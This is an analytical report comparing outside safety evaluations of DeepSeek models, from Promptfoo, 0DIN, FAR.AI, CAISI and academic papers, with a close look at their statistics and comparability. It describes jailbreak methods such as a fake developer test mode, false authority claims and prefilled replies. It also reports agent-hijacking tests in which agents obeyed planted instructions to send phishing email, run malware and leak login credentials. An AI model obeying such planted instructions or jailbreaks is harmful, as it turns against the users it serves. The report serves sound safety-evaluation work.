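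A third case involves a much smaller model. PointGuard AI's *PointGuard Labs Report* describes tests of "a version of" R1 and warns that the results may not apply to other versions. The cybersecurity company NuSummit identifies the model tested on PointGuard's platform as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The full R1 has nearly 450 times as many parameters. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* covers what appear to be the same tests, which it credits to AppSOC. It describes the results as failures of "DeepSeek's R1 model", with an average failure rate of 81.8% over six categories. That description omits the model's size and PointGuard's warning.

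### Promptfoo's scores for four releases

Promptfoo published scores for several DeepSeek models under the same 39 category names, so the scores look more comparable than results from separate companies. They appear in reports including *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* (2025), *DeepSeek V3 0324 Security Report* (2025) and a report on V3.2-Exp (2025). A higher pass rate means a safer result.

| Test | R1 | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.2-Exp |
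|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 39 categories | 53.5% | 42.7% | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Prompt injection (CyberSecEval) | 55.6% | 28.9% | 82.2% | 26.7% |
| Malicious code | 33.3% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 24.4% |
| Graphic content | 37.8% | 24.4% | 0% | 31.1% |
| Intellectual property theft | 55.6% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 91.1% |

The averages fall and then rise, but pass rates for individual categories often move in opposite directions. From R1 to R1-0528, the pass rate for violent crime fell from 66.7% to 6.7%, while the rate for religious bias rose from 26.7% to 66.7%. The average gives both categories the same weight. A tester who counted only weapons, drugs and crime, and not bias or unauthorised business commitments, would get a different average from the same responses.

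The drop of 13 points from R1 to R1-0528 is too large to be sampling error if each test used about 1,700 independent prompts, the number that Promptfoo's failure counts imply. But the two tests may have used different prompts. Sauter writes in *What are the Security Risks of Deploying DeepSeek-R1?* that Promptfoo's software uses models to write the harmful requests, and that an attacking program can then revise them in response to the target's answers. The attack can therefore differ between models even when the tester doesn't change the configuration.

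Sauter's initial scan of R1 gives a rough idea of how much results vary for a single model. R1 failed 62% of the methamphetamine tests and 57% of the weapons tests in that scan, compared with 76% and 44% in Promptfoo's March report. The March pass rates are all multiples of one forty-fifth, so each category probably had 45 prompts. With so few prompts, chance alone could explain gaps of this size, so a change of 13 or 14 points in one category is weak evidence that two versions differ. Chance does not explain the 60-point drop for violent crime, although a change in the prompts or the host could have contributed.

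Promptfoo does not say who ran the DeepSeek scans or through which host. *How to Red Team Foundation Models* explains that Promptfoo's scans send requests to a provider's API, and its example reaches R1-0528 through OpenRouter, so the host could vary. The company also invites outsiders to submit results for models missing from its directory.

Some of the text around the scores also needs caution. The reports on V3-0324 and R1-0528 quote a "Dr. Jane Doe", with a different job title at DeepSeek in each, which looks like leftover placeholder text. All four reports list the same "severity findings" (three critical, five high, 15 medium and 16 low) because these numbers count the test categories at each severity level, not the model's failures.

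The scores give a reason to doubt that each DeepSeek release is safer than the last. They are weaker evidence that R1-0528 is less safe than R1. CAISI's evaluation of both models is more useful for that comparison.

### Whether R1 and V3.1 faced the same 0DIN tests

0DIN lists a risk of 68.8% and 371 vulnerabilities for R1, compared with 25.1% and 135 for V3.1. These percentages are almost certainly based on more than the 16 randomly sampled evaluations shown in each entry. On its newer scoreboard, 0DIN calculates attack success rates by dividing the number of vulnerabilities by the number of tests. If it calculated risk the same way, it ran 539 tests on R1 and 537 or 538 on V3.1.

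The two models probably faced nearly the same tests, because the totals are almost equal and 14 of the 16 jailbreaks shown for V3.1 also appear in the R1 sample. 0DIN does not publish the full list of tests with these entries, so this is an inference. If it is right, chance cannot explain a 44-point gap.

The ratings of the 16 sampled evaluations add nothing to this evidence, because V3.1's list is R1's list moved up by one place, although most of the jailbreaks are the same. R1's ratings begin 1.4, 2.9, 3.8 and 2.3. V3.1's begin 2.9, 3.8 and 2.3, continue in R1's order, and end with 1.4. Genuine measurements of two models would not produce this pattern, so the ratings cannot describe how each model responded.

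0DIN's *DeepSeek V3* makes the apparent improvement harder to interpret. V3 is older than R1, but its risk is 21.9%, with 118 vulnerabilities, which is slightly better than V3.1's result. Its 16 ratings are the same set of numbers in another order. Taken at face value, the three results suggest that R1 was unusually vulnerable, not that DeepSeek's models improved steadily. If 0DIN ran V3.1 in non-thinking mode, the drop in risk from R1 to V3.1 might be largely due to the mode.

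The V3 entry may not describe the original V3. 0DIN labels it "deepseek/deepseek-chat", and the sampled jailbreaks are dated August to November 2025. On DeepSeek's API, deepseek-chat referred to four later models during those months. The label also fits OpenRouter's naming style, so the scan may have used a different host with different weights under that name.

The way 0DIN collects jailbreaks could also favour newer models. According to *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025), 0DIN runs each submitted jailbreak on every model in the programme and rewards the submission if any model scores at least 70%. 0DIN had more than 450 tests by the end of July 2025, three weeks before DeepSeek released V3.1. If it kept them, over four-fifths of the tests in the comparison are older than V3.1. Researchers could have developed those jailbreaks against R1 but not against V3.1. They could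 also have developed them against V3, so this alone does not explain why R1 did so much worse than V3.

#### Changes to 0DIN's tests and scoring

Later 0DIN results will also be hard to add to the series. The collection has grown to 1,697 tests, according to 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, and some models in the rankings were given only 1,385 of them. The scoring has changed as well. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes automated tests that check a response for particular technical content. According to Thal's *JEF Framework Expansion* (2026), 0DIN expanded the system to seven scoring attributes in March 2026, after the DeepSeek scans.

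The average attack success rate on 0DIN's scoreboard depends on which models 0DIN includes, so it can fall without any change in a model. An earlier copy of the rankings puts the average at 18.0% over 22 models, and a later copy puts it at 7.2% over 26. GPT-5.4 has the same result in both, 492 successful attacks in 1,385 tests. Llama 4 Scout, which had the highest rate in the earlier copy at 62%, is missing from the top of the later one.

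Other companies' scores show how much results depend on the choice of tests. Lakera's *DeepSeek-V3 Risk Report* gives V3 a risk score of 89.46 out of 100, about four times 0DIN's figure for a model of the same name. SPLX reports a security score of 72.60% for V3.1 and says its own "Hardened Prompt" improved the results. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) states that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. That ratio could mean 11% against 1% or 88% against 8%, so it cannot be compared with another report's rate for a newer DeepSeek model.

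### FAR.AI's test of V4-Pro

FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The requests concerned cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4-Pro refused all of them when the researchers asked directly. They then tried three attacks:

- A public jailbreak, which imitates a developer's test mode, succeeded on 100% of requests. It took about 15 minutes of work and needed only the user's message.
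- A false claim of special authority succeeded on 99.6%. It took about 45 minutes to develop and also used the system prompt.
- A prefilled response, which makes it look as though the model has already approved the request, succeeded on 99.6%. It took about 150 minutes and required control over the start of the model's reply.

The *Security Stress Test* doesn't give the number of prompts, but one failure in 250 would produce 99.6%, so the researchers may have used a few hundred. They also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the successes are less likely to have been empty answers that a judge mistook for compliance. The judge, the number of attempts per request and the reasoning mode are unknown.

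FAR.AI's V4-Pro results cannot be compared directly with its 2025 study. The study measured how harmful a distilled model was after fine-tuning, while the V4-Pro test measured how often jailbreaks worked on the unaltered model. FAR.AI has since published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker must spend to find a jailbreak that works across requests. None of the leaderboard's first four models was from DeepSeek.

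#### Built-in safeguards or an API filter

FAR.AI attributes V4-Pro's refusals to the model's "built-in safeguards". The API test cannot establish this, because a refusal looks the same to a user whether it comes from the weights or a filter. If the API's filter blocked some of the direct requests, the downloaded weights would refuse fewer than 100% of them.

The successful attacks are easier to interpret. Harmful text reached the researchers, so the weights must have produced it and any filter must have let it through. The 98% to 100% figures therefore show a failure of the whole service, including the weights.

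Researchers could settle the question about refusals by sending the direct requests to a copy of the published weights, much as CAISI did when it ran V4 on rented processors. They could also count the API responses that ended with a filter's stop code. Until someone does this, the 100% refusal rate describes DeepSeek's API in May 2026, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a score for V4-Pro's weights.

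#### The jailbreak that carried over from V3.2

The strongest evidence in these reports about change between versions comes from FAR.AI's test of a public jailbreak, which someone had written for V3.2 and shared on social media. FAR.AI used it unmodified on V4-Pro, and it worked on every request. The other reports are weaker evidence because a new model's score may be worse if the attackers had better methods or adapted them to that model.

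This should have given V4-Pro an advantage. DeepSeek had months to find the jailbreak and train the new model to resist it, and attacks designed for one model often work less well on another. The 100% success rate is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek had not fixed this weakness, in either the weights or the API's filter, by the time of FAR.AI's test. The weakness also matters in practice because an attacker with no special skill could copy one piece of text and reuse it for many different requests.

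The result does not show whether V4-Pro is safer than V3.2 overall. FAR.AI gives no success rate for V3.2 on the same requests. If the jailbreak had worked on 70% of them with V3.2, V4-Pro would be more vulnerable to it, and if it had worked on all of them, the two models would be tied at 100%. V4-Pro might also resist other attacks that V3.2 did not. FAR.AI tested the preview, which DeepSeek replaced with the general release three months later.

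Both sets of weights are public, so another group could run this jailbreak on V3.2, the V4-Pro preview and the general release with the same requests, settings and judge. Adding a few weaker jailbreaks would make a tie at 100% less likely.

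## Tests of V3 and R1 under the same conditions

V3 and R1 offer the best-replicated comparison between two DeepSeek releases. Both have 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek built both on V3-Base, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. It then post-trained each separately. In early 2025, at least four outside teams tested V3 and R1 and used the same prompts and judge for both models, and DeepSeek did the same. In most of these tests, R1 gave more harmful answers than V3 to plain requests. The tests gave conflicting results on which model is easier to jailbreak.

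*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CNSafe, a set of questions in Chinese and English based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark that follows a similar standard. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied mainly R1 but included V3 for comparison. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used requests from HarmBench.

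| Tester | Prompts | Judge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1,120 in-house questions, HarmBench and jailbreaks | GPT-4o | Filter off |
| Ying and colleagues | 3,100 CNSafe cases and 1,000 jailbreak prompts | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with human checks | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 200 from HarmBench, plain and with jailbreaks | Llama-Guard | Without DeepSeek's filter |
| Zhou and colleagues | Seven test sets of 200 to 5,694 prompts | GPT-4o for most tests | Not stated |
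| Zhang and colleagues (China Unicom) | Multiple-choice questions and about 460 risky questions | Not stated | Not stated |

The three teams that don't state how they accessed the models also don't give a temperature or system prompt. If any of them used DeepSeek's API, the API's checks may have blocked some harmful answers from both V3 and R1 and narrowed the gap between the two.

### Plain harmful requests

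The next table shows the share of responses that each test counted as harmful. For tests that reported a safety rate, the figure is 100% minus that rate. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means R1 did worse.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in-house questions | 17.6% | 25.2% | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench, R1's reasoning hidden | 33.0% | 42.0% | +9.0 |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench, R1's reasoning included | 33.0% | 65.0% | +32.0 |
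| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, HarmBench | 18.0% | 30.0% | +12.0 |
| Ying and colleagues, CNSafe in Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | +13.2 |
| Ying and colleagues, CNSafe in English | 12.9% | 62.2% | +49.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, AirBench | 61.2% | 48.4% | −12.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, help with cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% | +7.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, misuse of a code interpreter | 17.8% | 50.4% | +32.6 |
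| Zhang and colleagues, risky questions in Chinese | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 |

R1 did worse than V3 in most of these tests, including tests with different judges. But the gap varies too much for a single figure to describe.

The percentages for the six HarmBench categories in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* imply 60 harmful responses from R1 and 36 from V3. Half of that difference comes from 28 requests about drugs and chemical or biological weapons, to which R1 gave 13 harmful responses and V3 gave one. The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 percentage points. On the other 172 requests, the gap is about 7 points, which chance could explain.

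AirBench, the largest test, is the clearest exception. It covers 314 kinds of risk from government regulations and company policies, and R1 was 12.8 points safer than V3 on it. GPT-4o judged the responses in both this test and DeepSeek's, so the choice of judge model doesn't explain the reversal, although the instructions to the judge may have differed. The mix of requests probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues found R1 less safe than V3 on cyberattacks and on code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs). In the code interpreter test, R1 was more than 50 points behind on social engineering. Readers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the paper depending on whether they are worried about hacking or breaches of company policy.

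The results for CHiSafetyBench are also mixed. R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions, compared with 59.8% for V3. The harm rates correspond to no harmful answers from R1 and about two from V3. In the multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, R1 was 71.4% accurate and V3 was 84.2% accurate. R1's lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it would help more people do harm. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, about a disputed reef, R1 recited the Chinese government's position instead of choosing an option. If the scoring counted such replies as wrong, R1 lost marks for avoiding a question.

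On some tests, both models score close to the maximum, with almost no difference between them. In DeepSeek's table of HELM scores, V3 scores 95.3 and R1 97.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of blunt harmful requests, while V3 scores 97.1 and R1 95.3 on XSTest. The first set has only 100 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, so the gap amounts to about two requests. The second has 450, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*.

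HarmBench scores for V3 and R1 can't be compared when different teams ran the tests. R1 scored 35 out of 100 for safety in DeepSeek's test with the reasoning included. It scored 0.47 out of 1 on HELM, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), and its result in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* corresponds to 70 out of 100. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, HELM sends 400 requests directly and uses its own classifier, while *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used 200 requests and Llama-Guard. These differences in testing changed R1's score by 35 points, more than most of the gaps between R1 and V3.

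A harm rate also doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers are. Zhou and colleagues took AirBench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two other models trained to rate helpfulness. R1's answers scored higher. In a simulated phishing test, both models tried to deceive the victim in every conversation, but R1's social engineering scored 2.89 out of 5 and V3's scored 2.17. R1 could therefore give fewer harmful answers than V3 on AirBench and still give more help in each one.

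### Whether chance explains DeepSeek's in-house gap

The in-house rates of 17.6% for V3 and 25.2% for R1 correspond to about 197 and 282 unsafe answers out of 1,120. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the 7.6-point gap would be

√(0.176 × 0.824 / 1,120 + 0.252 × 0.748 / 1,120) ≈ 0.0173, or 1.73 points.

The gap is 4.4 times its standard error, with a 95% interval of about 4.2 to 11.0 points. If the models were equally safe, a gap this large would occur about once in 100,000 tests.

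But the answers are not independent, because half the questions are translations of the other half. A model that answers the Chinese version unsafely is more likely to do the same in English. If ρ is the correlation between the two results, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + ρ). In the worst case ρ is 1, the translations add no information, and the standard error is 2.44 points. The gap is then 3.1 times its standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The interval widens to between about 2.8 and 12.4 points.

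Both models also answered the same questions, but DeepSeek published only the total number of failures, 282 for R1 and 197 for V3. The evidence for a difference is weakest if the models never failed on the same question. Even then, and with perfectly correlated translations, the gap is 2.7 times its standard error, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time if the models had the same failure rate. The models probably failed on many of the same questions, which would make the evidence stronger.

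The calculation doesn't cover every source of error. The questions are grouped into 28 topics, so a weakness on a few could have a large effect on the total. R1 was worse than V3 on illegal behaviour (28.9% against 17.3%) and harmful behaviour (32.5% against 17.5%), but slightly better on discrimination (19.7% against 20.3%). Ying and colleagues found R1 clearly worse on discrimination in both languages.

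Judge errors could also produce a gap of this size. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample, but DeepSeek doesn't report the agreement rate for each model. If the judge mislabelled 5% of V3's answers as safe and 5% of R1's as unsafe, those mistakes alone would create a gap of 10 points. There is no evidence that its errors were so one-sided, and the other teams' results make it less likely that one judge caused the whole gap.

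### Chinese and English prompts

Ying and colleagues report in their introduction that R1's average attack success rate was "30.4% higher" than V3's, and that the average difference between Chinese and English was 21.7%. Both figures are gaps in percentage points. The results section gives the first as 31.25%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both 31.25 and 21.7 can be calculated exactly from the published rates for four risk categories. Averaged over both languages, R1's rate was 42.3%, nearly four times V3's 11.1%. If 30.4% were a relative increase, R1's rate would be only about 14.5%.

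| CNSafe category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

V3's rate was only 3.6 points higher in English than in Chinese, while R1's was 39.8 points higher, so the average gap of 21.7 points is a poor summary of either model. Ying and colleagues write that both models did worse in English in every category, but V3 did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct.

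R1's tendency to skip reasoning in Chinese could explain part of the difference. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that when R1 was asked about cultural values, it usually reasoned for 500 to 700 tokens in English but often gave no reasoning in Chinese. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 and its distilled models were safest when they had to answer without thinking. If R1 also skipped its reasoning on many Chinese CNSafe questions, it might have refused more often, and the judges would have had less harmful text to read. Nobody has checked this on CNSafe, but counting the Chinese responses that contain reasoning would be a simple test.

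In DeepSeek's in-house test, R1's rate of unsafe answers in English was at most 50.4%, lower than the 62.2% that Ying and colleagues found. Half of DeepSeek's questions were in English, and the rate would be 50.4% only if every unsafe answer had been to one of those. The two tests used different questions and judging instructions, and some of the 62.2% may come from harmful text in R1's reasoning, though Ying and colleagues don't say whether their judges read the reasoning.

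Across 50 languages, DeepSeek's safety scores for the unfiltered models were nearly equal, at 75.3% for V3 and 74.2% for R1. Scored the same way, the original in-house results in Chinese and English were about 80.8% for V3 and 73.7% for R1. The gap shrank from 7.1 points to 1.1 because V3 did worse in the wider set of languages, while R1 stayed about the same. V3 scored below 60% in one language and R1 in none. R1's disadvantage on plain requests may therefore apply mostly to English and, to a lesser extent, Chinese.

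### Jailbreak prompts

The direction of the gap is much less consistent when testers add jailbreaks.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, jailbreak templates | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, jailbreaks written by R1 | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, WildGuard jailbreaks | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| Ying and colleagues, jailbreak version of CNSafe | 95–100% in many categories | Typically 80–95% |

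In another test, attacks succeeded less often against R1. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that 35 kinds of attack had an average success rate of 34.9% against R1 and 39.1% against its "non-reasoning version". That version is presumably V3, though it could be V3-0324, which was already available when the paper appeared in June 2025.

Across the four tests in the table, V3's rates vary more (36% to 100%) than R1's (about 73% to 95%). This may be because weak jailbreaks work on R1 but not on V3, while strong ones work on both. DeepSeek paired templates with questions at random, which probably produced many weak attacks. For the jailbreak version of CNSafe, language models rewrote the questions and safety experts then refined the attacks. Differences in attack strength could explain why the gap between the models closes, but not why R1 did better than V3 in some tests.

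R1's reasoning may help it against certain attacks. Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which R1 identified the danger in its reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer. In other cases it identified the danger but complied anyway, or the jailbreak led it to treat the request as acceptable. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often reasoning helped. The 6.5-point gap in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* could be due to chance, but the 10.6-point gap in R1's favour on WildGuard's 810 prompts is too large to be explained by chance.

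### Whether reasoning training caused the gap

Ying and colleagues attribute R1's higher rates to its exposed reasoning, which they say gives attackers new openings. Their main test can't show this because the CNSafe questions were fixed in advance, so no attacker used R1's reasoning to write a better prompt. Visible reasoning could still have raised the score if the judges counted harmful text in it. R1 did better than V3 on the jailbreak prompts, where new openings for attackers should matter more.

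A more plausible claim is that training R1 to reason made it less safe. The best support comes from experiments on other models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), the harmful score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after reasoning training. This is an increase of 43.7 percentage points, not 43.7% as the paper states. Two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model, one of them DeepSeek's distilled version, also had much higher harmful scores than the original.

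The Qwen model had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and further training could have eroded those refusals. R1, however, started from V3-Base rather than the finished V3, so its training could not have eroded V3's refusals. DeepSeek gave V3 and R1 different training data and rewards, including a reward model for R1's safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* states that R1 had not had extensive safety training, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's later account of 106,000 labelled prompts. R1's safety data may have been less effective than V3's, or the rewards for solving problems may have outweighed the rewards for refusing. Neither explanation would mean that learning to reason makes a model unsafe.

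Results from another company's models give some evidence that reasoning doesn't make models less safe in general. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason first. OpenAI's filters may have contributed to both results, but o1 as offered was still safer on this test.

R1 also seems able to recognise harmful requests without reliably refusing them. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) gives an example in which R1 recognised a risk in its reasoning and then complied. The researchers instructed R1 to refuse clearly whenever it detected a risk, and used its responses to train smaller models to be safer. This suggests that DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse more often without losing its reasoning ability.

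The output format accounts for part of the gap, as DeepSeek's HarmBench scores with R1's reasoning hidden show. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge R1's reasoning and answers separately:

| Test | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% |

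The WildGuard figure for answers doesn't match the 73.9% attack success rate given elsewhere in the paper, a rate that implies 26.1% of answers were safe. On AirBench, 38.8% of V3's answers were safe, and even R1's reasoning was safer than that. On the code interpreter test, R1's answers alone were much less safe than V3's, so visible reasoning can't explain that gap.

The thinking-off experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that reasoning before an answer can affect safety even when the weights stay the same. But forcing the models to think for longer also made them safer than they were by default, so more reasoning doesn't always mean more harm. Testing V3 alongside R1, with R1's thinking on and then off, would show how much of the safety gap disappears when R1 answers at once. Any remaining gap would come from the weights, but it could still be due to differences in safety data or rewards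 rather than reasoning training. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, DeepSeek would have to train two copies of V3-Base with the same safety data and rewards, and teach only one to reason.

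## Tests of later releases by a single evaluator

Few testers have run the same safety test on several of DeepSeek's later releases. The best-known comparison comes from CAISI, which evaluated R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025. All three models seem to have complied with at least 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, so the test barely distinguishes them. Differences were clearer in a smaller study from the same month, including a large fall in successful jailbreaks between V3-0324 and V3.1.

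### R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in CAISI's 2025 evaluation

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on the three DeepSeek models and four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private, but for the DeepSeek models it means that DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results.

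R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably responded to at least 94%. Ticong gives a range of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. The DeepSeek range excludes R1-0528's 94%, so it may describe only the other two models or be based on a different measure.

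The largest possible gap between two of the DeepSeek models is therefore about six points. Whether that exceeds the margin of error depends on the number of requests, which NIST's summary doesn't give. With 50 requests, 94% and 100% would differ by three answers, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time between equally safe models. With 100 requests, they would differ by six answers, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Even a real gap of six points would matter little to an attacker who succeeds almost every time with either model. A weaker jailbreak that succeeded less often might have shown a difference between the versions.

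Agent hijacking is a more promising test for comparing versions because the published rates are well below 100%. Agents running on R1-0528 followed an attacker's planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

Only a few percentages are available for the other two versions. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* states that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none. These figures don't show that V3.1 was easier to hijack than R1, because they come from different tasks. The ratio of 12 for R1-0528 doesn't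 provide a percentage to compare with them, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

NIST's ranking gives some evidence about whether security improved in later versions. V3.1 came out three months after R1-0528 and was apparently no more secure against jailbreaks or hijacking. The ranking also puts R1-0528 ahead of R1, whereas Promptfoo gave R1-0528 the worse average. CAISI's result should count for more because CAISI ran the model weights itself, while Promptfoo doesn't say which host it used. But NIST's summary gives no error bars for the ranking and no indication of whether V3.1 was in thinking mode.

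#### Censorship as a separate measure

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did. According to Ticong, V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese responses to one set of questions. In a later report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

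R1-0528 was thus the most secure of the three versions by one measure and the most censored by another. Chinese benchmarks may score political answers the opposite way. CNSafe, the test set that Ying and colleagues used for V3 and R1, has a category for violations of core socialist values, so an answer that follows the government's position could count as safe there and as a fault in CAISI's test. A score that combines political questions with questions about weapons or fraud could therefore show a version becoming safer or less safe, depending on whose standard it uses.

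#### Objections to the evaluation

CAISI published the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored models, calls the evaluation a political attack on open-weight models. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than US ones with heavy safety training, but objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama, and used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce.

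The first objection is only partly right, because gpt-oss has open weights. The second objection matters for tracking versions because only CAISI can run the private requests on the next DeepSeek release, so the comparison ends if CAISI stops testing or publishing. However, private requests are less likely to end up in a new version's training data.

CAISI has been slow to publish before. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that it tested R1 within a week of the model's release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

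### What CAISI changed in 2026

CAISI's report on V4-Pro, released in May 2026, covers capability and cost but includes no safety tests. CAISI ran the model at maximum thinking, with DeepSeek's recommended temperature, top-p, token limit and system prompt. It checked for configuration errors by reproducing the score that DeepSeek had reported on a science benchmark. These are good practices for safety tests too, but the report can't show whether V4-Pro refuses more harmful requests than V3.1. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint report from July 2026, also focuses on capability.

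CAISI returned to safety tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (17 July 2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI included DeepSeek V4 for comparison. CAISI ran the test before the general release of V4-Pro and the July revision of V4-Flash, so it must have used a preview of V4.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 |
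| Harmful requests | Overtly malicious requests | 30 malicious cyber requests, plus sensitive biology questions |
| Jailbreak | A common technique | For cyber, the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Hijacking | Simulated phishing, malware and theft of login credentials | HijackEval, with public attacks and an automated search |
| DeepSeek results | 94% for R1-0528 under a jailbreak | Shown in charts, without exact values |

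#### The jailbreak test

The 30 cyber requests cover activities including developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading defences. Each states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cybersecurity tasks are legitimate in other contexts. CAISI first sent the requests without a jailbreak, then with the public jailbreak that worked best on each model. Model graders judged whether each response fully complied. CAISI also counted how many of the relevant details each response contained, since a jailbroken model may comply without giving useful information.

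Choosing the jailbreak separately for each model suits a comparison between versions, because it doesn't favour one that happens to resist a particular attack. It can also inflate the score. If CAISI chose and scored the jailbreak on the same 30 requests, some of the best jailbreak's success would be due to luck. Suppose that each of 30 jailbreaks has a 20% chance of success on each request and that the results are independent. The best one would then score about 36% on average. For hijacking, CAISI avoided this problem by choosing attacks on one set of scenarios and testing them on another. It doesn't describe using separate sets for the cyber requests.

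A set of 30 is also small for comparing versions. If the rates are near 50%, two versions have to differ by about 25 percentage points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

#### The hijacking test

In HijackEval, agents work in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, and CAISI plants the attack in one of these. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, with four tasks that an attacker might want the agent to carry out. It also ran a program five independent times per model to search for attacks against that model, and recorded the success rate of the best attack found after each candidate attack. This second test is better for comparing versions, because two models that both eventually fail may differ in how many candidates the program needs to find a successful attack.

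No public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted the automated search for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is potentially more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, which include DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions less often than those models did. These findings compare V4 with a competitor in mid-2026, not with V3.1.

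#### Whether any safety test stayed the same

CAISI does not identify any of its July 2026 safety tests as unchanged from 2025. It refers readers to the 2025 report only for descriptions of capability benchmarks. The jailbreak test appears to have changed, because 30 yes-or-no verdicts can't give the 2025 rate of 94% (28 out of 30 is 93%, and 29 out of 30 is 97%). In 2025, CAISI must have used a different number of requests or calculated the rate another way, for example from several responses per request.

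HijackEval may be new as well. In earlier hijacking experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich with simulated environments for office work, travel, Slack and banking. HijackEval also simulates office work, but CAISI describes it as its own private benchmark. A hijacking rate for V4 therefore isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates for R1 to V3.1.

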